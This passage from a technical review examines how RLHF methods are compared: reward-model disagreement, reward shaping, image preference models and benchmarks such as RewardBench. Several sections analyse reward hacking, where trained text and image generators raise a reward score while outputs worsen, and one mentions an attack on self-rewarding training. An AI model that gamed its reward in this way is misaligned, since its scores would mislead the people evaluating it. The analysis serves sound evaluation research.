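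Lee and colleagues describe the same effect in a rival training method, MO-ODPO, which labels the better of two responses by a weighted sum of several rewards. Unless the rewards share a scale, the one that varies most determines the label, so MO-ODPO rescales each reward using its lower and upper bounds. But these bounds are sensitive to extreme values. If one response scores 50 and the others score between 0 and 5, rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 puts all the others between 0 and 0.1.

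If a paper calculates its scaling numbers from the methods it compares, adding another method can change every method's score. Lee and colleagues measure hypervolume from a point slightly below the worst result of any method, so their figures can change in this way. Scaling against a fixed set of reference responses, published with the scores, avoids the problem and lets later papers use the same scale.

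### The conditions of generation

A comparison can use the right arithmetic and still be unfair because the methods produced their responses under different conditions.

One such condition is how hard each method has optimized. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this with ARGS, a way of steering a fixed model while it writes. At each step, ARGS takes the most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and chooses a token by combining the reward with the model's own probability. When they raised the weight on the reward from 0.5 to 2.0, the average reward went up, but at the higher weights GPT-4 judged the steered responses as good as or better than the unsteered ones less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward for each token lowered the average reward, but GPT-4 judged the responses more favorably.

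At a high weight, scoring capped and uncapped ARGS with the reward model that steered generation would have ranked them in the opposite order to GPT-4. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help, but it has the drawbacks that Gao and colleagues found when comparing different algorithms. Plotting each method's score against KL divergence is more informative than reporting a single point, but it requires the starting model's probabilities as well as the finished outputs.

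Response length can also distort the comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a bias toward longer responses among the standard limitations of Bradley–Terry reward models. A researcher can correct for this by plotting the score gap between the two methods' responses to each prompt against the length gap, fitting a line, and finding the predicted score gap at equal length. For example, if method A leads by 0.9 points on average with responses 300 tokens longer, and the line rises by 0.4 points per 100 tokens, the extra length accounts for 1.2 points and A trails by 0.3 at equal length.

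The correction assumes that the extra length adds no value. If A's responses are longer because they answer the whole question, the correction removes a real improvement. Reporting the result with and without the correction shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Limiting response length is a cruder remedy, and it can lower a method's score by cutting off its responses.

Sampling temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, it always picks the most likely one. Suppose method A's response at temperature zero scores 3, but at temperature 1 half its responses score 3 and half score −3. Method B always scores 1. A then wins by 2 points at temperature zero but loses by 1 point on average at temperature 1. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a policy on fewer responses, so raising the temperature may lower the trained policy's score less than that of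 the model it started from. A fair comparison uses the temperature at which people will run the models, or several temperatures if that is unknown.

Changing the prompts can also reverse a ranking, even when the rest of the scoring stays the same. Wang, Lin and colleagues compared plain ARGS with a version called Minmax, which rescales rewards using the lowest and highest scores among ten candidates. With Qwen3-8B, Minmax scored 0.01 points higher than plain ARGS on HH-RLHF and 0.12 lower on SHP. With Llama 3, it scored 0.03 lower on HH-RLHF and 0.23 higher on SHP.

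Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. In another test, the team added random noise to the reward guiding plain ARGS on SHP, and the method's score rose from 3.26 to 3.31. Noise should not help, so differences of about 0.05 can probably arise by chance. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.23 are harder to dismiss, and they have opposite signs. The team also tuned the weight on the reward separately for each setting, so the prompts may not be the only cause. A paper that tested only one of these combinations could have reported either method as better, depending on which combination it used.

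### How much public reward models disagree

Everything so far assumes a single reward model. Switching to another can affect the results more than any of the choices above, because public reward models often rank the same responses differently.

Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how much public reward models disagree. They had Qwen3-8B write ten responses to each of 300 HH-RLHF prompts, without any steering, and ranked the responses with three public reward models. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and for each prompt they counted how many pairs two reward models put in opposite orders, which is the Kendall tau distance.

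| UltraRM-13B compared with | Kendall tau distance (of 45) | Share of pairs in opposite order | Prompts with the same top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 18.13 | 40.3% | 19.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 13.95 | 31.0% | 35.7% |

The share of pairs is the distance divided by 45, so the two measures are equivalent. Two random rankings would disagree on 50% of pairs and agree on the top response for 10% of prompts. UltraRM and the newer Skywork model are closer to these random levels than one would hope for two scorers of the same quality.

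UltraRM agrees with the older Skywork model on 69% of pairs, slightly less often than the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another. Agreement rates depend on which responses are paired. Ten responses from one model to one prompt are often similar, so many of these disagreements may be over pairs that people would also find hard to rank.

Reward models can also disagree when they are trained on the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined 25 reward models that performed almost equally well on data like their training set. They diverged on other data, particularly when they came from pretraining runs with different random seeds. Disagreement also tended to grow as a policy trained against one of them. The figures for UltraRM come from an unsteered model, so disagreement about optimized responses could be larger, even between reward models with equal benchmark accuracy.

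A simple calculation shows what such disagreement does to a measured lead. Suppose one scorer prefers method A to method B on a share w of prompts, and a second scorer agrees with the first on a share a of pairs. If the disagreements have nothing to do with which method wrote which response, the second scorer prefers A on a share

1/2 + (2a − 1)(w − 1/2)

If the first scorer rates A higher on 70% of prompts, a second scorer that agrees with it on 69% of pairs will rate A higher on 57.6%. At 59.7% agreement, the figure drops to 53.9%. A still leads in both cases, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to about 8 or 4. With 300 prompts, the standard error is about 3 points, so the researcher might not detect the smaller lead.

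Averaging over more prompts can recover a lead that has shrunk in this way, but it doesn't help when the disagreement between scorers depends on the method. If the second scorer penalizes long responses and A produces longer ones, A's lead can turn into a deficit that adding prompts won't remove.

### Rankings under a second scorer

Wang, Lin and colleagues propose using one reward to guide a model and a separate one to score it. They treat alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses a reward, and the model responds by maximizing it while staying close to its original behaviour.

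In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses these values as the reward with a KL penalty of weight 1, the trained model still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the developer instead uses a reward of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the model gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average value on the user's original scale is 1.69.

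The practical version passes each reward through an S-shaped curve with an upper bound, centred on a threshold calculated for each prompt. The team compares it with the raw reward and with two simpler transformations, Minmax and Meanstd (which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation). The main results use the same reward model to guide and to score. To check that the gains are not specific to one reward model, the team also guides with one and scores with another. Controlled decoding, listed in the table, steers a model with a small network trained to predict the final reward.

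| Steering method and model | Guided by | Scored by | Raw | Minmax | Meanstd | Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, Llama 3 8B | Skywork-Llama | Skywork-Qwen | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.09 | 3.40 |
| Controlled decoding, Qwen3-8B | UltraRM-13B | Skywork-Llama | −0.97 | −1.07 | −0.86 | −0.66 |
| ARGS, Qwen3-8B | Skywork-Qwen | UltraRM-13B | −4.58 | −4.60 | −4.60 | −4.52 |

Stackelberg shaping still ranks first in all three rows. Its gain over the raw reward is 0.31 when the guide and scorer are UltraRM and the older Skywork-Llama. The gain is only 0.06 when they are UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen, which disagree more. The team concludes that more disagreement between guide and scorer leads to a smaller gain.

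This is plausible, and the calculation above predicts it, but these two numbers are weak evidence for it. The gain of 0.31 is on Skywork-Llama's scale and the gain of 0.06 is on UltraRM's, and the steering methods also differ. The smaller gain may not be real. In a separate experiment with controlled decoding, the team found an improvement of 0.06 on UltraRM's scale and called it indistinguishable from noise. Win rates under the second scorer, for the same responses, would have allowed a fair comparison.

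The ratio of two gaps between methods can be compared across reward models, because shifting or rescaling a model's scores changes every gap by the same factor. With Llama 3 and ARGS, Meanstd scores 1.50 points below the raw reward under Skywork-Llama and Stackelberg shaping scores 0.17 above it, so the deficit is about nine times the gain. Under Skywork-Qwen, the deficit is 0.11 and the gain is 0.20, so the deficit is about half the gain. Both reward models rank the methods in the same order, but Meanstd's deficit is much larger relative to the gain under Skywork-Llama.

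GPT-4's verdicts agree with Skywork-Qwen here. GPT-4 rated the Stackelberg responses at least as good as the raw responses 59.3% of the time, and the rate was the same against Minmax and Meanstd, so there was no sign that Meanstd was much worse than the other two. The 59.3% is hard to interpret because it counts ties as successes. If GPT-4 called a fifth of the comparisons ties, two equally good methods would each reach 60%.

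The ranking below first place is less stable than first place itself. With Qwen3-8B and controlled decoding on HH-RLHF, Minmax scored highest of the three alternatives to the Stackelberg method, at 3.17, when Skywork-Qwen both guided the decoding and scored the responses. But Minmax was the weakest of the three according to GPT-4, which rated the Stackelberg responses at least as good as Minmax's 76% of the time, compared with 69% for each of the other two. With 300 prompts per comparison, the 7-point difference could still be partly chance.

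Stackelberg shaping stayed first under each second scorer, but it is the researchers' own method. A comparison by an independent team that tuned all the methods equally would be stronger evidence.

Large effects are easier to reproduce with a different evaluator. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that cut a model's answer quality from about 90% to 51%. Replacing GPT-5 with the much smaller Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B as the evaluator changed the result by at most 1.0 points. However, the test covered only one attack, one model and one dataset, and neither evaluator is a public preference reward model.

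## Preference models as yardsticks for image generators

Researchers who compare image generators commonly report scores from several public reward models, usually ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), all from 2023. People in this field call them preference models, but they serve the same purpose as reward models for text, scoring images instead of written responses.

An older standard measure, FID (Fréchet inception distance), compares a set of generated images with a set of real photographs and ignores the prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) had people rank images from nine systems, and FID's results correlated with the human rankings at −0.90. The systems were three generators, each at three settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly a generator follows the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues suspect that high settings produce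 vivid images that people like but that look less like ordinary photographs.

### Four preference models and their human data

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took real users' prompts from the public DiffusionDB collection and had annotators from a data-labelling company rank four to nine images for each. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on choices made by users of their free web app, who judged images generated from their own prompts. The user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie, and a new image replaces the rejected one.

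For *Human Preference Score v2* (HPS v2), Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors to compare real photographs and images from nine generators. The researchers first used ChatGPT to remove style words from the DiffusionDB prompts, about 15% of which named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) added newer generators and better photographs in *HPSv3*.

| Model | Human data | Built on | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on HPSv3's test set |
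|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons by hired annotators | BLIP | 65.1% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | About 584,000 choices by 4,375 app users | CLIP | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 798,090 choices by contractors | CLIP | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons, many with 9 to 19 judges each | Qwen2-VL-7B | 76.9% | 76.9% |

CLIP and BLIP are networks pretrained to match images with text, and Qwen2-VL-7B is a language model that also accepts images. Ma and colleagues also trained a CLIP model under the same conditions as HPSv3, which scored only 63.5% on their test set. Most of HPSv3's advantage there seems to come from its larger network, not from the new data alone.

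HPS v2 scored 83.3% on easier test pairs than those on which ImageReward scored 65.1%. Two annotators agreed with each other on 78.1% of HPS v2's pairs and on 65.3% of ImageReward's. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time on GLIDE, a weak early generator, against Stable Diffusion 2.0, and 65.2% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0. A comparison of two fine-tuning methods applied to one generator will usually resemble the second case. Wu and colleagues also chose HPS v2's training settings by accuracy on the same test set, so the 83.3% is probably a little too high.

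Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted users' choices better than their human experts, who scored 68.0%. The experts were friends and colleagues guessing what a stranger had wanted, so the result does not mean that PickScore judges images better than people do. Random guessing scores 56.8% on this test because the scoring gives half a point when either the prediction or the label is a tie.

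The ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3 papers also compare automatic and human rankings of whole generators, which is closer to how researchers use the scores. The table gives each model's correlation with the human rankings.

| Scorer | Xu: 6 generators | Kirstain: 45 variants of 4 generators | Ma: 11 generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| ImageReward | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
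| PickScore | – | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| HPS (first version) | – | 0.67 | – |
| HPS v2 | – | – | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | – | – | 0.94 |

The best scorer in each column is the one that column's paper introduces. ImageReward's perfect correlation covers only six generators, which the researchers ranked themselves after picking each one's best image out of ten. Its correlation is much lower on the other two sets. PickScore does about equally well on Kirstain's data and on Ma's, which is better evidence than a high figure from its own developers.

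### From an image to a table of scores

PickScore and HPS v2 compute scores in the same way. One half of CLIP turns the prompt into a vector, and the other half turns the image into a vector with the same number of entries. The score is

score = scale × (text vector · image vector)

where the dot product measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. HPS v2 reports scores with a scale of 100, and PickScore uses a scale that CLIP learned. Training on preference pairs moves the vectors so that preferred images score higher. Ma and colleagues show that the loss, although the papers write it as a KL divergence, equals the Bradley–Terry loss when one image is preferred.

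ImageReward combines image and text features inside its network, and a small extra network then turns the result into a score. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score to make training less sensitive to inconsistent labels. The text reward model of Fang and colleagues also predicts a mean and a standard deviation in much the same way.

Scores from the CLIP-based models lie close together. On HPS v2's 800 animation prompts, the average scores of 20 generators range from 23.3 to 28.2. Some papers don't multiply the scores by 100, so the same result may appear as 27.1 or 0.271.

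*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) gives a typical comparison of its own method, DMPO, with other ways of fine-tuning SDXL, an open image generator. These are the scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore and HPS multiplied by 100.

| Method | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, no fine-tuning | 22.03 | 26.61 | 0.51 | 5.99 |
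| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.24 | 26.75 | 0.58 | 5.92 |
| MaPO | 22.13 | 26.82 | 0.62 | 6.12 |
| DSPO | 22.56 | 26.84 | 0.68 | 5.96 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.56 | 27.09 | 0.76 | 5.99 |
| DMPO | 22.64 | 27.30 | 0.86 | 5.94 |

The small differences in score are not negligible. Diffusion-DPO raises PickScore by 0.53. If PickScore's scale is 100 and the gap is the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 63% chance that a person would prefer the fine-tuned model's image.

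DMPO comes first on three of the four scorers, and people also preferred it in the paper's user study. On the aesthetic predictor, which rates an image's looks without using the prompt, it scores below the model it started from. The order of the weaker methods depends on the scorer. MaPO ranks below supervised fine-tuning on PickScore but above it on HPS and ImageReward.

The four columns are not independent measures, however. PickScore and HPS v2 both fine-tune CLIP, and the HPSv3 team trained partly on samples from the Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPS v2 datasets. A generator can also share training data with the model that scores it. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains its generator on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore. Such a generator may get a high PickScore partly because both models learned the preferences of the same app users.

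### Which rewards the methods trained on

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Xu and colleagues point out that such a model does not supply the probability of a whole image, which PPO needs, and this complicates RLHF. DDPO, the method of *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), treats each denoising step as an action with its own probability. *DPOK* (2023) also uses reinforcement learning and adds the usual KL penalty. It penalizes the sum of the divergences at each step, which is an upper bound on the divergence for the final image.

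Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, passes the gradient of the ImageReward score directly back into the generator instead of using reinforcement learning. It does this at a randomly chosen step among roughly the last ten of 40, because ImageReward scores don't reliably separate good images from bad ones before then. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that Diffusion-DPO applies the DPO objective over the whole denoising path.

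*Flow-GRPO* (2025) and *DanceGRPO* (2025) adapt GRPO, the algorithm that *Rufus-Air* used for text, to generators that normally turn noise into an image deterministically. Both add randomness at each step so that the policy can explore alternatives. *DanceGRPO* also covers video.

Papers vary a lot in how the training reward relates to the scores they report. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the training rewards for several of these methods, and the table shows them beside what the papers measured. The table also includes TDPO-R, from *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), which reserves one preference model for evaluation.

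| Method | Training signal | Reported measures |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO (2023) | Aesthetic predictor, file compressibility, or match between the prompt and a generated caption | The same rewards, against the number of reward queries |
| ReFL (2023) | ImageReward | Automatic scores and human comparisons |
| Diffusion-DPO, as tested beside DMPO (2025) | Preference pairs | PickScore, HPS, CLIP, aesthetics, ImageReward |
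| TDPO-R (2024) | Aesthetic predictor, PickScore or HPS v2 | The training reward, with ImageReward as a separate check |
| Flow-GRPO (2025) | GenEval (a test of objects and their arrangement) and PickScore | Text-rendering accuracy, PickScore and separate quality metrics |
| DanceGRPO (2025) | HPS v2.1 and CLIP | Several benchmarks, including HPS v2.1 |

Reporting the training reward is reasonable when comparing how fast algorithms raise a given score, as DDPO set out to do, but it is weak evidence that the images got better. *Learning What to Trust* (2025) credits DanceGRPO with improvements of up to 181% on benchmarks that include HPS v2.1, one of the rewards DanceGRPO was trained on. Scores can also guide choices outside training. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) uses HPS v2 and PickScore to examine how its main setting affects results.

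Using the same reward does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), the paper on DRaFT, another gradient-based method, reports that DDPO's original code for the aesthetic predictor reward had a bug. DRaFT's developers wanted to compare the two methods on this reward, so they asked the DDPO team for corrected results.

### When the score rises and the images get worse

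Papers on image generation, such as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), usually call overoptimization reward hacking.

Early fine-tuning on reward models changed the images in ways that were easy to see. When DDPO trained Stable Diffusion on the aesthetic predictor with animal prompts, realistic animals turned into artistic drawings. When it trained on compressibility, the backgrounds disappeared. Models trained with DRaFT sometimes lost diversity and repeated patterns specific to the reward.

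Hong and colleagues studied the problem more systematically in January 2026. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that interprets and generates images, at 1B and 7B parameters. They used four reward settings: HPS alone; an object detector that checks for the requested objects; a language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt; and HPS combined with the detector. Training ran for about 3,000 steps, during which they tracked the results with eight scorers.

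With HPS as the reward, the HPS and aesthetic scores rose, while the scores for composition and prompt matching fell. With the detector or the language model as the reward, the score used as the reward rose, while the HPS, aesthetic and image-quality scores fell. PickScore showed no consistent upward trend in any setting. In the HPS run, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

HPS produced images with glowing backgrounds and oversaturated colours, while the detector and the language model produced plain scenes built around one object. All four settings produced structural errors such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

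To test whether reward models penalize such errors, the team collected 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, one clean and one that people had marked as containing artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from chance with this many pairs. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, and ImageReward in 68%, counting ties as half. The detector and the language model gave both images the same score in most pairs. Training a policy on HPS therefore gives it little reward for avoiding extra limbs.

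In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o rated the trained models on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. The table shows results for the 7B model. ArtifactReward, the team's own additional reward, penalizes structural errors.

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
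| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| HPS and detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

HPS training made the images prettier and less realistic. The drop in the total depends on the benchmark's weights, which are 70% for consistency, 20% for realism and 10% for aesthetics. With equal weights, the total would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515.

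The 1B model's results fit the team's account less well. With HPS as the reward, GPT-4o rated the model higher on all three qualities, including realism (from 0.355 to 0.452) and consistency (from 0.242 to 0.296). But according to the scorers that tracked it during training, its composition and prompt matching got worse. The small model started from a low level, so it may have improved in general while also acquiring the artifacts. GPT-4o may also have overlooked them. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings of the trained models, and the team's human evidence covers only the 202 pairs.

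Ma and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DanceGRPO for 300 iterations on each of ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3. They found that training on any of the four improved the images, but that training on HPS v2 also added meaningless accessories, unrequested objects and decorative spots of light. Training on HPSv3 did this much less. Their evidence is a selection of pictures without counts, and they developed HPSv3 themselves.

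### Proposed remedies

Some of the trouble comes from how GRPO uses the scores. It generates a group of images for one prompt and, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out, gives each an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences here, as it can when researchers standardize scores by prompt. HPS scores of 27.0, 27.1, 27.1 and 27.2 give the same advantages as scores of 26.1, 27.1, 27.1 and 28.1, so GRPO pushes the policy equally hard in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the best image to the worst 55% of the time in the first group and 88% in the second.

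*Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes part of the reward hacking in image models to this inflation of negligible gaps. It replaces each image's score with its win rate in pairwise comparisons against the others in the group. Comparing two similar images is usually easier than giving each a well-calibrated score, and a win rate ignores the size of the gaps. But if the judge must pick a winner between two equally good images, win rates will still differ by chance, and GRPO will amplify those differences too.

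In Hong's experiment, adding the detector as a reward alongside HPS raised the 7B model above its starting point on all three of GPT-4o's ratings. The team still saw oversaturation and structural errors in the images, as one would expect if neither reward penalizes them.

ArtifactReward targets the gap by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that accepts images, with the question of whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "no". An automatic procedure refined the question's wording using about 200 example images. ArtifactReward preferred the clean image in 80% of the test pairs, though that figure may be too high because the team tuned the question on images of the same kind. Training with ArtifactReward raised realism in every setting, for both model sizes, and usually lowered aesthetics. With enough training, the policy could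 presumably learn to exploit this reward too.

A held-out scorer detects the problem but does not prevent it. TDPO-R's use of ImageReward looks sensible because ImageReward did better than HPS on the artifact test. But ImageReward still got nearly a third of the pairs wrong, so a policy could add quite a few artifacts before the average ImageReward score fell.

New human comparisons can also expose weaknesses in older preference models. HPS v2's accuracy is 18 points lower on HPSv3's test set, which includes newer generators, than on its own. Ma and colleagues report that HPS v2 gives identical scores to three of the newer generators. A team using HPS v2 to compare strong generators could therefore miss differences that people see.

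### Compared with the evidence for text

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) says that visual models are more susceptible to reward hacking than language models. A plausible reason, given by Hong and colleagues, is that text tasks more often have answers a program can check. But none of these studies optimizes an image policy and a text policy by comparable amounts. Visual models may also seem more susceptible partly because their errors are easier to see. An extra limb is easier to notice than the wrong distances to Seattle's airport in the fluent prose from Coste's experiment.

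There is fairly good direct human evidence that preference models can select images people prefer. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the random seed and adding phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. People preferred PickScore's choice to an ordinary image from the same generator 71.4% of the time. Ma and colleagues used different preference models to choose among four generators and then refine the image over several rounds. In a study of 100 pairs, people preferred the images chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. Both studies collected human judgements of optimized outputs, which many text experiments with gold reward models lack.

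The image evidence is weaker on how quality changes as training continues. Gao's experiments on text show a gold score rising and then falling as measured optimization increases. Hong's curves track several scorers over training steps, but none of those scorers serves as ground truth, and DRaFT's developers and Hong describe losses of diversity without a corresponding human measurement. These image studies also don't repeat AlpacaFarm's test, which trained each method once on simulated preferences and once on human ones, so they can't show whether a preference model's scores would favor the same training method as people's judgments.

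## How reference reward models are themselves tested

The accuracy figures for HPS v2 and PickScore both measure how often the model gives the higher score to the item people preferred in a pair. Developers test text reward models the same way and advertise the results, which influences which public models become yardsticks. Whether these tests identify good yardsticks is less clear. Most studies of the benchmarks examine whether high-scoring reward models train policies well, but a model that does may still be unreliable for comparing finished policies.

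### RewardBench

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on comparisons held out from older datasets, such as OpenAI's summarization data. Annotators disagree about these pairs so often that accuracy peaks at 60% to 70%, which makes it hard to tell a good reward model from a very good one. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench to avoid this problem. Most of its labels have a reason that someone can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the rejected response.

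Each item has one chosen and one rejected response, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

| Section | Items | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough answer to a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly, an answer to the question asked over a polished answer to a slightly different one |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests, and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words |
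| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or mathematics over a version with a mistake |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Whatever annotators preferred in four older datasets |

The overall score is an average of the section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight. ArmoRM, the leader at the time, scored 74.3 on Prior Sets and 96.9, 76.8, 92.2 and 97.3 on the other four sections, for an overall score of 89.0.

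An average like this can hide a serious weakness. UltraRM-13B, which Fang and colleagues used as a gold model, scored a refusal higher than harmful text on only 18% of the dangerous requests and 21% of the offensive ones. On harmless requests that contained alarming words, it scored the helpful answer higher 95% of the time. UltraRM apparently rewards answering almost anything. It may still be a reasonable gold model for ordinary questions, but a study using it to compare safety methods could easily rank them backwards.

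Lambert and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out how RewardBench scores relate to results in RLHF, and they did not claim that a high score makes a reward model useful.

### RewardBench 2

By 2025, the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. *RewardBench 2* replaced the pairs with harder items. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions people had asked chatbots. The team checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty common tests of language models.

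In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, each item has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

Part of that drop comes from the format. If the three comparisons within an item were independent, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would get all three right on 73% of items (0.9³), a drop of 17 points with no change in difficulty. But the comparisons share a correct response, so errors tend to occur together, and the format alone should lower the score by somewhat less than that. The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder prompts and subtler mistakes.

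The hardest domain is precise instruction following, where prompts include constraints such as "Answer without the letter u". A program checks whether each response obeys the constraint. All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so that the correct one does not stand out by being better written. Three of Skywork's first-generation reward models scored between 37.5% and 42.5% in this domain, compared with 73% to 76% overall.

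Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 78.4% overall on *RewardBench 2* but 50.0% on precise instruction following. Skywork reward models showed the same weakness when used for training in the 2025 checklist paper and in *Rufus-Air*, which used this 8B model. When choosing a yardstick, a reward model's score in the relevant domain is more useful than its average.

The Ties domain tests how far apart a reward model's scores are as well as their order. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer and give them similar scores. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5. The order is right, but the gap between two equally good answers (1.0) is larger than the gap between a correct and a wrong one (0.5), so the model loses part of the credit. Such gaps affect the mean reward when the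 model is used as a yardstick. A method that happened to answer "red" more often would look better even though its answers were no better.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Both benchmarks mostly test whether a response is correct, safe or on topic. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, wanted a test closer to what people prefer and to what a reward model is given in training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), measures 12 quantities in 12 domains and has two parts.

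The first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, cast by 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models. The second part uses 2,555 questions with checkable answers, taken from five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and instruction following. For each question, one language model wrote 32 responses, and the team drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong response. The wrong responses therefore contain mistakes the model made on its own, while many of RewardBench's rejected responses contain planted bugs or answer altered prompts.

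Accuracy on the votes can't get close to 100% because each label is one person's opinion. A group of LLM judges reached 68.6%, and Athene-RM-70B, the best of the reward models that Frick and colleagues later tested in training, reached 66.6%. But when the team added up Athene's predictions to rank the 20 language models, the result had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking. Individual errors largely cancel over thousands of votes, as they did for AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

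### Strong on one benchmark, weak on others

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares reward models on seven benchmarks. Besides those already described, it uses RMB, which includes choosing the best of several responses; RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model still penalizes mistakes when the style is attractive; and JudgeBench, which draws pairs from difficult tests of language models. The table gives percentages.

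| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| LDL-Reward 27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
| Skywork 27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.4 | 66.5 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
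| GPT-4o as judge | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork V2, 0.6B on Qwen3 | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 67.6 |
| Skywork V2, 8B on Llama | 96.4 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 80.0 |

The two columns have different ceilings, so INF-ORM's fall from 95.1 to 64.2 is less informative than the changes in ranking, and 64.2% is respectable for predicting single votes. Skywork's 0.6B model scores 10 points below INF-ORM on RewardBench but beats it on both parts of PPE and on RMB, even though INF-ORM is more than 100 times larger. GPT-4o also scores well below the top reward models on RewardBench but above them on the same three tests.

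The Skywork team saw the same thing across 31 open reward models. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on the other benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. If a researcher uses two high-ranking models to check each other, the check may therefore be much less independent than expected.

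In these tests, a developer compares its own products with those of competitors. Skywork's 8B Llama model also scores a surprisingly high 77.3% on human votes, well above the LLM judges that Frick and colleagues tested. One possible explanation is that its training data overlaps with the test pairs.

In other cases the two versions of RewardBench agree closely. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two versions' scores for 17 of its own reward models. But three of those models were deliberately trained on reversed labels, and any sensible benchmark would rank them last. Agreement was weaker among models from other developers, possibly a sign, according to the paper, that some of them had been fitted to the original RewardBench.

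### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

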